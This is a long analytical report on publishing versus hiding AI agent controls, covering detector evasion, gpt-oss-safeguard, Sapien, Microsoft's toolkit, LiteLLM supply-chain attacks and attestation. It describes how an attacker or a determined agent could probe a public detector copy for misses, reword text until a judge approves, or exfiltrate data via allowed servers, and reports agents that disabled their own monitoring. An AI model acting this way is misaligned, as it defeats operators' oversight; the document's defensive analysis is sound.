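Developers made such distinctions long before AI agents. Cofone and Strandburg quote a 2014 paper on the discussion site Reddit, which published its code at the time. Reddit kept one component secret, a "vote fuzzing" program that protected its rankings from automated spam accounts. The US tax authority, by contrast, keeps secret both its formula for choosing which tax returns to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer.

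### Why learned detectors are the hard case

A programmer who finds a bug in a rule can usually identify the lines that cause it, and correcting them removes the bug for every input that triggers it. A detector's mistakes can't be traced to particular lines because they result from millions or billions of numbers acting together. Retraining the detector on one mistake may leave similar ones in place or create others. For example, Anthropic's improvements to its detector carried over to only about half of the attacks that Apollo had withheld.

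According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), traditional systems rely for security on a small set of components that behave the same way every time, such as a hardware setting that stops a computer from running data as if it were a program. A language model's behaviour can vary, and a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for an attacker to look for. Learned defences can remain brittle against attackers who know about them and adapt to them.

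A downloaded copy makes looking for that 1% much easier. If a detector misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If a control misses 1% of attacks and the live system stops after three refusals, an attacker succeeds about 3% of the time and leaves entries in the log. With a private copy of the control, the attacker can make 500 attempts unnoticed, with a 99.3% chance of finding at least one miss, and then needs only one attempt on the live system. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for the same chance to about 5,000, which is still not many for a computer.

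Real misses aren't independent, and the calculation assumes that the private copy behaves exactly like the live detector. A different policy, a different threshold or random variation in the model's answers could change the result. Keeping part of the detector private therefore gives an operator some protection, even if the rest is public.

### What OpenAI released, and the objection to it

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of two detectors on 29 October 2025. They have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. OpenAI made them by further training its existing open-weight models.

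OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and the content to judge, then return a decision and their reasoning. A developer can change the policy by editing the text. A traditional detector has to be retrained when the policy changes, because it learns the policy only from thousands of examples that its maker has labeled. OpenAI designed the gpt-oss-safeguard models to label messages and conversations, so a developer who wants them to judge an agent's tool calls has to write a policy for that.

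OpenAI presented the release as a way to share an approach it already used in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning of this kind takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. OpenAI tested the models with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, argued that organisations should be able to "freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

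The open models differ from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares all three on a test in which a model has to apply several policies at once and scores only if it gets all of them right. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The differences were small on two public tests. An attacker can therefore study models related to OpenAI's own detector, which remains private.

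David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, objected that publishing the models "can help attackers as well as defenders". He expected the release to make it easier to get past these detectors "and other similar safeguards" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). The risk to other safeguards matters more for companies that never adopt the models. Nolan explains that an input that misleads an open model sometimes misleads a closed one as well, so publishing one detector can weaken others.

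Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing defences might cause "short-term pain" but expected it to make them robust in the long term. That has been true of ciphers, where cryptographers could replace a broken design with a better one. Whether it will hold for detectors is less clear, because nobody yet knows how to build one without exploitable errors. Researchers can use a detector's open weights to develop a stronger one, but companies that installed the original have to replace it.

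Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave a different reply. He thinks determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, so it is worth publishing tools that developers can use against less determined ones. This is a good reason for a small company without a detector to welcome the release. But as Swire pointed out, attackers can share what they learn, so if one determined person works out how to mislead a public detector and posts the method, less determined people can use it too.

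OpenAI's report says little about such attacks. It calls robustness to adversarial prompts less important for these models because "the recommended use cases are internal only", meaning that users wouldn't talk to the detector directly. That is weak reassurance for an action control, because an internal detector still reads text that outsiders may have written. The report's adversarial-prompt tests also measure how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against.

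The design gives operators one protection, because each supplies a policy that the attacker may not know. Operators lose that protection if they use a public policy unchanged. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. These save developers work, but a developer who uses them unchanged is running a detector whose weights and instructions are both public.

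Auto-review, the detector in Codex, has the opposite arrangement, with a public default policy and private weights. An attacker needs both to test the exact detector in private, so withholding either one helps the defender. Withholding the weights probably helps more, because an attacker who knows what a detector is for can often write a similar policy but can't guess billions of weights.

### The controlled agent as a reader

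Older debates about publishing security research considered two groups of readers, people who might repair a system and people who might attack it. Publishing an AI agent's controls adds a third reader, because the agent, unlike a cipher or a cash machine, can read the code that restrains it.

What an agent learns depends on where it finds the code. A model trained on the code has learned an old version and may reproduce it inaccurately. An agent can find the current version on the web, and users' discussions of its weaknesses. Files on the machine where the agent runs can include the operator's settings as well as the code.

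A product installs its program files on the machine whether or not its source code is published. An agent that can't open those files still learns something about the rules each time a control refuses an action.

An agent that doesn't know the rules wastes time on actions that the control will refuse, so some designers show it the rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, instruct an agent to write a plan that includes the security policy of each tool call. The agent must then choose a plan that needs as few human interventions as possible.

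### Sapien

A Google system described by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Sapien* goes further by creating a new policy for every task. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model receives no emails or web pages at this stage, so hostile text in them can't influence the policy. A separate program then checks every tool call against the policy.

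The policy can depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of allowed tools would have to permit all payments. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, then permit a payment only if the recipient is a sender in those transactions and the amount appears there too. If code can't check a condition, such as whether an email is a faithful summary, the policy can send a yes-or-no question to another language model.

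Sapien adds the policy, the code of each check and the reasons for the rules to the agent's prompt. When it refuses a call, it reports which argument failed which check and shows the code again. Tiffany and colleagues expect this to help an agent plan, find another approach when the policy is too strict, and return to the user's task if something has misled it.

On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks involving hundreds of tools, the control Sapien refused 233 actions, and the agent resolved 84% of these refusals within one retry. On tasks the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20% fewer steps with Sapien. On AgentDojo, a set of shorter tasks, refusals were rarer but harder to recover from. Only 17 of 54 led to an allowed call, mostly because the task required the refused action and there was no other way to do it.

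These results suggest that an agent can make good use of its rules, but they don't isolate the benefit of showing it the rules. Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools and with no policy, but not with a hidden Sapien policy. A successful retry also shows only that the control accepted the new action. If the control relies on another language model's judgment, an agent might reword its email until that model approves it, and that would count as a recovery. Showing the agent the reason for a refusal is therefore safer when code makes the decision than when a trained model does.

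An agent could use a control's published code to work around its rules. An agent that has learned to avoid human approvals because they slow it down isn't necessarily choosing safer actions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Hiding a control's code does little to stop an agent that has permission to change the control, so the operator has to remove that permission whether or not the code is public.

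In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, that the agent knew the policy, and that every learned check on the agent's actions would give the answer the attacker wanted. They then asked whether any permitted sequence of tool calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that each policy ruled out.

| Test | Attacks | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
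|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32% | 65% |

This is close to Kerckhoffs's test for a cipher, because the figures include only the protection that remains when the adversary knows the rules. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task needed, Sapien's fixed rules still left about a third of the attacks possible. In 84% of those, telling a harmful action from a harmless one depended on the meaning of some content, which code couldn't judge. An operator would want a learned detector for those cases, and the detector is the part of the control that publication weakens most.

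Each of Sapien's policies also lasts for only one task. An agent that studies the policy for one refund task learns little about what the next task's policy will permit, whereas a company's list of trusted servers may stay the same for years.

### One control and three agents

Suppose the engineer's company publishes its whole control except the keys. Anyone can read the sandbox code, the list of trusted servers, and the detector's weights, policy and threshold. The agent has again failed to upload the test report to the internal drive, and it knows everything the company published.

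A careless agent tries to finish the job but misjudges what the engineer would accept. Tiffany and colleagues mention a real browsing agent that couldn't find a page, so it looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. If a careless agent can read the list of allowed servers, it can see that the public file-sharing server isn't allowed, and it may tell the engineer that the upload failed. In the AgentDojo tests, agents that could see a list of allowed tools almost never tried anything else, and the list blocked only one call in all the runs. A careless agent doesn't choose its words to get past the detector, so the detector misses its mistakes about as often as it did before publication. Publication does little harm with careless agents and may help, although an agent could still treat every server on the list as suitable for a confidential report.

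Publishing a control can help an attacker who manipulates an agent by planting instructions in a file. The attacker usually has to write the instructions in advance and may never see what the agent did. They would have to guess which servers a secret control allows and how its detector will react, but with a public control they can look up the servers and test their instructions on a copy of the detector first. Publication does the most damage in this case, nearly all of it to the detector and the list of allowed servers. The sandbox still refuses every server that isn't on the list. Tiffany and colleagues hope that a clear reason for the refusal might bring the agent back to the engineer's task, but they give no figures for how often that happens.

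A determined agent is itself trying to get the report out. It may have many opportunities across tasks, and it can remember or write down what the control refused. If it can read the files on its machine, it could learn the rules and the list even if they were never published. It couldn't get the detector's weights this way if the detector runs on a vendor's servers, because there is no copy on the engineer's laptop. Publishing the weights would give the agent a model to practise on, although it would have to download and run that model somewhere, and the sandbox can limit both.

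The company can't rely on the detector to stop this agent, though the detector may still catch and record some attempts. It has to rely on the network rule, keys that the agent can't reach, and files that the agent can't change. It would need all of these even if the code were secret. The network rule's list of allowed servers needs the most attention, because a determined agent can use any server on it that accepts uploads from strangers.

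## Reuse, shared faults and tampered packages

Most companies that run agents will install existing network rules, policy engines and detectors rather than write their own. The reuse argument for open release rests on four premises: a good control is expensive to build, a shared control gets more testing than a private one, common interfaces let operators move their rules between products, and small operators would otherwise have no controls.

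Companies can also share a closed control, as Amazon's gateway customers do. With an open release, an operator can install the control without a contract, run it on its own machines, change it, and keep using it if the maker stops maintaining it.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under the MIT licence. Operators can install its seven packages separately. The central one is a policy engine, and others give agents cryptographic identities, limit their resources or shut them down in an emergency.

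Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains how the engine connects to frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI already have points where outside code can run. When an agent is about to call a tool, the framework passes the call to the engine, which checks it against the operator's rules before the tool runs. Operators can write these rules as plain settings or in one of two policy languages, Rego and Cedar. Microsoft reports that 99% of checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so they add little delay.

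The engine can check only the actions that a framework handles itself and passes on, so Microsoft's claim that it intercepts every action is too strong. Toyoda and colleagues concluded that neither a policy engine inside a harness nor Microsoft's own gateway was certain to check most routes, so an adopter would still need a sandbox underneath.

Microsoft also says the toolkit is the first to use "deterministic" enforcement to address all ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. A deterministic engine always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. To guard against the hijacking of an agent's goals, the toolkit relies on a classifier meant to infer the agent's intent. Gooding (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security*, considers this classifier the hardest component to evaluate.

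### A rule format separate from the engine

Rules written for one product may not work in another. For example, Docker's harness and Claude Code can reach different decisions from the same allow, ask and deny rules. In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, a common format for stating where, when and how an agent's host program applies a policy. Microsoft says its customers had been building their own mixtures of classifiers and custom checks, and had to rewrite the same policy for each framework. This supports the premise that controls take a lot of work to build, although Microsoft has an interest in saying so.

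The specification names eight points at which a policy can apply: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The operator writes a manifest file that connects policies to these points. The policy engine is separate.

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The agent requests its email tool and supplies an address. Before running the tool, the host program takes a snapshot that includes the tool's name and arguments. The specification's software converts the snapshot into a standard form, adds the results of any detectors the operator has connected, and passes everything to the policy engine. The engine finds an outside address and returns "deny", so the host doesn't send the email. The engine can also return "allow", "warn" or "escalate". The same manifest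 gives the same verdict in Python and JavaScript programs.

The verdict depends on what the host puts in the snapshot, because the software keeps no memory between checks. For example, a rule might forbid outside emails only after the agent has read a confidential document. If one framework records that the agent read the document and another leaves this out, the same rule could block the email in the first framework and allow it in the second. Microsoft's tests check that different versions of its software return the same verdict when given identical snapshots, but they can't check whether every framework builds the snapshot properly. An operator who moves a policy to a new framework therefore has to test it again.

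Microsoft's example manifest uses version 0.3.1-beta of the specification, so the format may still change. Microsoft describes the toolkit as a runtime for production agents, and the launch announcement doesn't call it a preview. But the toolkit's next version will adopt the specification as its policy language, so an operator who wrote rules in April may have to convert and retest them within a year.

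### Who uses it and who has checked it

Most of the evidence of adoption comes from Microsoft. At launch, the agent-building platform Dify offered the toolkit as a plugin, and connections to several other frameworks were available. Outsiders had contributed a module for analysing failures and a connection to Microsoft's agent framework. CrewAI has publicly endorsed the specification. This evidence shows that developers can install the toolkit easily, but it doesn't include any named company that relies on the toolkit to control live agents.

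Microsoft counts more than 9,500 tests for the toolkit and also feeds the code random inputs to look for crashes. Those are good habits, but a maker's tests mostly cover failures its developers thought of. On 7 April, five days after the release, Gooding found no third-party audit and no independent validation of the classifier, though it was too early to expect either. Gooding's publisher, Socket, also sells security products. The later independent test by Toyoda and colleagues didn't check whether the toolkit's gateway made correct decisions.

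Microsoft hopes to hand the project to a foundation so that no single company controls it. Gooding points out that Microsoft will manage the transfer and sells several of the agent products that the toolkit would govern. The code was still in Microsoft's repository when the specification came out in June. If Microsoft stopped maintaining the code, the MIT licence would let others continue from a copy, but they would have to do the maintenance they had hoped to avoid.

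LiteLLM, an older project, offers a better test of the premise about shared testing. It is an open-source gateway between applications and AI models, and it can also control agents' access to tools. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. According to LiteLLM, the security company Veria Labs has audited it, independent researchers have reported flaws through a reward programme, and another security company, Trail of Bits, has found flaws and proposed fixes in a programme run with OpenAI. A gateway that one small company wrote for itself would get almost none of this scrutiny. But LiteLLM hired Veria Labs and started the reward programme only after attackers, drawn by its popularity, had tampered with its releases in March 2026.

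### One hundred operators and one fault

Sharing a control changes both how many operators are likely to have a faulty one and whether they have it at the same time. Suppose 100 operators each build a control, and each control has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. On average, 30 operators have a faulty control. Now suppose they all adopt one better-tested control with a 5% chance of a serious fault. The average falls to five, but there is a 95% chance that no operator has a faulty control and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

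| | 100 separate controls | One shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one control is faulty | 30% | 5% |
| Average number of operators with a faulty control | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that no operator has one | About 3 in 10^16 | 95% |
| Chance that at least half have one | About 1 in 45,000 | 5% |
| Chance that all have one | About 5 in 10^53 | 5% |

Each operator, thinking only of itself, should choose the shared control, since its own risk falls from 30% to 5%. Someone responsible for all 100, such as an insurer or a regulator, also has to consider what happens if they fail together. Let each failure cost 1, and let a failure of all 100 at once cost an extra *S*. The expected costs are

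separate: 30  shared: 5 + 0.05 × *S*

The separate controls are cheaper only if *S* exceeds 500, meaning that the joint failure costs more than six times as much as 100 separate ones. That seems unlikely for 100 unrelated companies that use coding agents. It is easier to imagine for agents that handle payments at a country's largest banks, because if the banks all failed together, customers couldn't turn to another one.

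The group could also split evenly between two independently built controls, each with a 5% chance of a fault. An average of five operators would still have a faulty control, but the chance that all 100 do would fall to 0.25%. However, the chance that at least half do would rise to almost 10%, and the group would have a second control to build and maintain.

The example leaves out how attackers choose their targets, a factor that favours separate controls. A fault does harm only if someone finds and uses it, and a fault in a shared control gives an attacker access to 100 victims with one search. If attackers were certain to find the shared fault but found only one in ten of the separate ones, the expected number of victims would be five with the shared control and three with separate controls. Separate controls lead to fewer expected victims whenever attackers are less than a sixth as likely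 to find a fault in a separate control as in the shared one. Small companies do sometimes escape attack because nobody bothers to target them, although automated searching makes this less reliable.

Other simplifications make sharing look worse than it is. Separate controls are rarely independent, because their developers use many of the same components. In April, LiteLLM had to repair its gateway after a security company reported a flaw in Anthropic's software kit for MCP, which other tool gateways also use. A shared fault also needn't affect everyone. One critical flaw in LiteLLM was in an optional login feature that was off by default, so most users were never at risk from it. And when the maker repairs a shared control, everyone who updates gets the repair, whereas 30 operators with separate faults must each find and fix their own.

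A shared control with no faults can still fail individual operators who configure it badly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6%, or nearly 300, accepted a default master key or required no key at all. Their operators had installed a free control but effectively left it open, which weakens the premise that small operators lack controls because they can't afford to build them. The finding also suggests a use for shared code that the premises leave out, because a maker can protect thousands of careless operators by changing one unsafe default.

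### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An attacker can also put harmful code into a control. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, somebody published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained code that collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

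Users had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. A company's build system typically requests a package from the registry by name and gets the newest version unless the company has specified an exact one. The registry identifies publishers by their credentials, so a file uploaded with stolen credentials looks like any other release. The new code then runs with whatever access the company gave the old code. That access is extensive for a gateway, which often holds the keys to the models and tools it controls. The company's restrictions on its agents don't stop the new code from stealing those keys, because it runs in the gateway and not through an agent.

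The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated release process to look for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack back to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took an access token from the Trivy project. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials but didn't shut out the intruder completely. About three weeks later, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish malicious versions of the scanner.

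*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release process: all its steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, and the process installed the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. A malicious copy of Trivy could therefore read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The project's early evidence indicated that the attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so a reader of the repository would not have found the malicious code.

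The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI carried out the quarantine, which is a reason to trust its timing, but nobody has reconciled the figures. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, a cutoff that covers all three reported periods.

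These figures don't measure the number of victims, since one company's build system can download a package many times. The harm also reached people who hadn't chosen LiteLLM themselves. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended directly on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A developer can record exact versions in a lock file, but FutureSearch notes that this protects only the developer's own builds. Someone who installs the finished library still gets the newest compatible LiteLLM. The 2,337 figure leaves out packages that depended on LiteLLM indirectly, so the full reach was wider.

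The widely repeated figure of more than 2,500 affected organisations refers to possible exposure, not confirmed theft. It comes from files that the attackers apparently collected from companies' build systems. SOCRadar analysed 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 appeared in the data before 24 March. Before that date, the malicious scanner was circulating but the LiteLLM packages weren't, so at most 103 of these organisations, or about 5%, could have been exposed first through LiteLLM. Some of the others may have installed the LiteLLM packages too, and the data may not cover individual developers' laptops.

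Because of a mistake by the attackers, their code started so many processes that machines crashed, and engineers who investigated traced the crashes to LiteLLM. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Without the crashes, the packages might have stayed up much longer.

LiteLLM removed the packages with PyPI's help, replaced its credentials, stopped publishing new versions and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. It compared its recent releases with the public source code, and Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release process with separate environments for tests, scans and publishing.

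### Updating too fast or too slowly

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the March packages. But if every user waited three days, no crash on a user's machine could give a warning during that time, so the warning would have to come from researchers who scan new packages.

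Waiting also delays repairs. After the attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, which didn't contain the attackers' code, until it released a verified version. But 1.82.6 had an ordinary flaw in the part of the gateway that checks access keys, which affected every release from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who moved to the clean 1.83.0 still had the flaw, and any who stayed on 1.82.6 permanently would never have received the repair in 1.83.7. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a tool that watches for security notices and lets urgent repairs through, as two popular update tools do by default. This works only if the maker publishes a notice, which Anthropic didn't do for the server-name flaw in its sandbox runtime.

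Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service didn't face this choice. The company fixed a later flaw in the gateway's login check on all its hosted systems before announcing it, while companies running their own copies had to install the update themselves. Small operators without security staff may therefore be safer using a hosted copy of an open control than running their own, though they then have to trust the host.

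### A second compromise in October

LiteLLM's improvements after March didn't prevent another attack. On 21 October its official release process built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to reach an internal tool, and from there gained control of the company's repositories.

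| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached users | Uploaded with stolen credentials, by the project's early account | Through the official release process |
| Official container image | Unaffected | Malicious |
| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 h 32 min (PyPI) | About 1 h 43 min |
| Downloads | 46,996 (FutureSearch) or over 119,000 (PyPI) | About 49,000 (Wiz) |

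The container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, had been the safe choice in March because it locked its components to specific versions. In October the image also contained the malware, and it stayed available almost an hour longer than the PyPI package.

LiteLLM normally required approval for every release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's credentials to remove the original rule anyway, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

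Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz supplied the October download count and found that someone was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. Nobody had publicly identified the October attacker when Martin wrote.

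### What closed software shares

Most of this could have happened to a closed product. Attackers can also steal its maker's publishing credentials, and its customers also install updates without inspecting them. In 2020 attackers put malicious code into official updates for Orion, a closed network management product from SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. Keeping the source private didn't protect those customers, and it prevented them from comparing the update with the code it was supposed to contain.

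Three of the weaknesses are more closely related to openness. The October attack began with a key in a public repository, the kind of accident NHS England feared when it closed its code. Far fewer people could have seen the key in a private repository, but cancelling it in May would have prevented the attack either way.

Developing in public adds a different risk, because strangers may be able to trigger automated jobs on the project's repository. The theft from Trivy exploited such jobs, and PyPI warns maintainers against allowing this. Developers can avoid the risk by publishing finished code and not automatically running changes that strangers propose, and everyone can still read and reuse the code.

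Makers of freely distributed software also often don't know who their users are. A company that sells a closed gateway can call its customers after an attack, but LiteLLM had to reach people who had downloaded its package anonymously, or who had never heard of it because another package had installed it for them. The October attack didn't affect paying customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release, who used a separate distribution channel. A project can maintain such a channel whether or not its code is public.

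The division between known and unknown users also affects security fixes. On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws, because attackers with AI agents can use a public fix as a "blueprint" before users have updated. Selected organisations will get the fix first, and the public release will follow with an advisory. This should protect companies in the registry that update promptly. A small operator outside it has to wait for the public release, and is in more danger until then if someone leaks the private fix.

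## Whether the published code is the code that runs

Reading LiteLLM's public repository would not have revealed the malicious code in its March 2026 packages, but users could examine the files installed on their own machines. Users of a remote service cannot examine the code it runs. The operator could publish a strict enforcement engine but run an older version, switch off most of the rules, or run no control at all, without changing the public repository.

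Published code can differ from the running code by accident. Cal.com's live service had diverged from its public code before the company made that code private. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, kept the chatbot's instructions in a public repository. Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed a change to code elsewhere in the system. xAI's explanation also quoted an instruction that Willison couldn't find in the repository's history. Staff were updating the repository by hand, and an operator who publishes a policy that way can easily create the same mismatch.

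Outsiders can send test requests to a service, but the answers are hard to interpret. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes how hosting companies offer the same open-weight model with different settings and safety filters. A host can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found this difficult to detect from outside. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), queries alone can't establish whether a deviation is a harmless engineering choice or a broken promise. A dishonest operator could also apply a control only to suspected testers.

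### Signed releases and reproducible builds

The weakest remedy is a signed release. The developer signs the program file with a private key, and the user's installer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show which source code the file came from or who used the key. LiteLLM's official release process signed the malicious version of October 2026.

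A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether the file a developer distributes was compiled from the published source. Two people who compile the same source normally get slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time, the folder path or the order in which it read the source files. If the developer removes these differences, anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. An outsider can then compile the published source and compare the result with the distributed file.

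Such a comparison would have exposed LiteLLM's March packages. It wouldn't expose an attacker who changed the source and let the official process build it, but anyone reading the repository could then see the change.

Few users will compile a program themselves to check it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds do nothing for users until independent verifiers rebuild the software and app stores or package managers act on the results. According to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, compiles the source of each app marked as reproducible and publishes the app only if the result matches the developer's file.

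This is enough for a sandbox or harness that users install on their own laptops, but it can't show which file a company has loaded onto its server.

### Attestation

Attestation can show whether the published code is the code that runs. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's operating system can't read or change. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware can then sign a statement containing the hash, using a key that the hardware or cloud company protects. A remote user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they expect.

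Apple uses attestation for the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. The devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running published software. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any privileged access that would let its staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage.

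Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. They say a hash indicates trustworthy code only if it can be traced to source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild.

Outsiders usually can't confirm that published code is the code that runs. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of protected hardware. For 88, the developers had left out the source code, a reference hash or program to compare it with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the hash for ten, including three that needed undocumented details from the developers. One Microsoft framework matched only after they used the same folder path as Microsoft's build system. Excluding academic prototypes raises the overall success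 rate only from 9% to 12%.

One of the failures was Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts. Its production program includes a signature made with a key that the developers don't disclose, so nobody else can build an identical file. Users can read the source and check the attestation, but they have to trust the developers that the two match. A newer version on different hardware did match.

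Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, only one of whom prioritized reproducibility. That developer said customers like the idea until they learn what checking involves, then settle for a "checkbox". Another had assigned an employee to the problem, and the work took five to six weeks. A company selling a security product can spare that much staff time, so the low success rate probably reflects weak demand more than technical difficulty.

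*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS in May and found that none offered hardware attestation through its model interface. The paper attributes this to product decisions, since several infrastructure providers already offer the technology.

### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to show that a remote agent runs the control, or guardrail, that its developer advertises. A guardrail can be a set of rules or a learned detector.

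Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with a fictional company, ALICE, which advertises that its financial assistant gives fact-checked answers. But the company has switched off the fact checker and told the assistant to promote ALICE shares. Users can't see this, and even an honest company might want to keep its assistant's instructions private. The paper's method therefore makes the guardrail public while keeping the agent secret.

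The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave loads the wrapper, and the hardware records its hash, *m*. Only then does the developer load the private agent, which the hash doesn't cover. When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*. The wrapper then requests a signed statement from the hardware, containing *m* and a second hash,

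d = Hash(x, r)

which ties the statement to that message and response.

The user can check the statement offline. They first verify that the signature leads back to the hardware provider, which was AWS in the tests. They then build the wrapper from its public source, compute its hash and compare it with *m*. Finally, they hash the message and response they have and compare the result with *d*. *m* wouldn't match if the developer had removed the guardrail, and *d* wouldn't match if the developer had edited the response afterwards.

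Sahara AI also lets users take the expected value of *m* from a program image that the developer has released. This is easier, but users then have to trust the developer's claim that the image came from the public source. Each new version of the wrapper has a new hash, so someone has to update the list of expected values.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a Telegram bot. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through a small server that applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. In the Telegram version, the signed statement covers the response but not the user's message, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question.

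### Results and costs

Jin and colleagues tested the checks by making ten changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed statement and 100 to the response. The checks detected all of them. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes every time, so the tests mainly show that the implementation works as designed. None of the tests involved an agent that tried to get around an unmodified wrapper.

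The enclave slowed everything down, mostly because of encryption and the extra steps in its network connection.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a chat response | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking chat safety | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Checking the facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |

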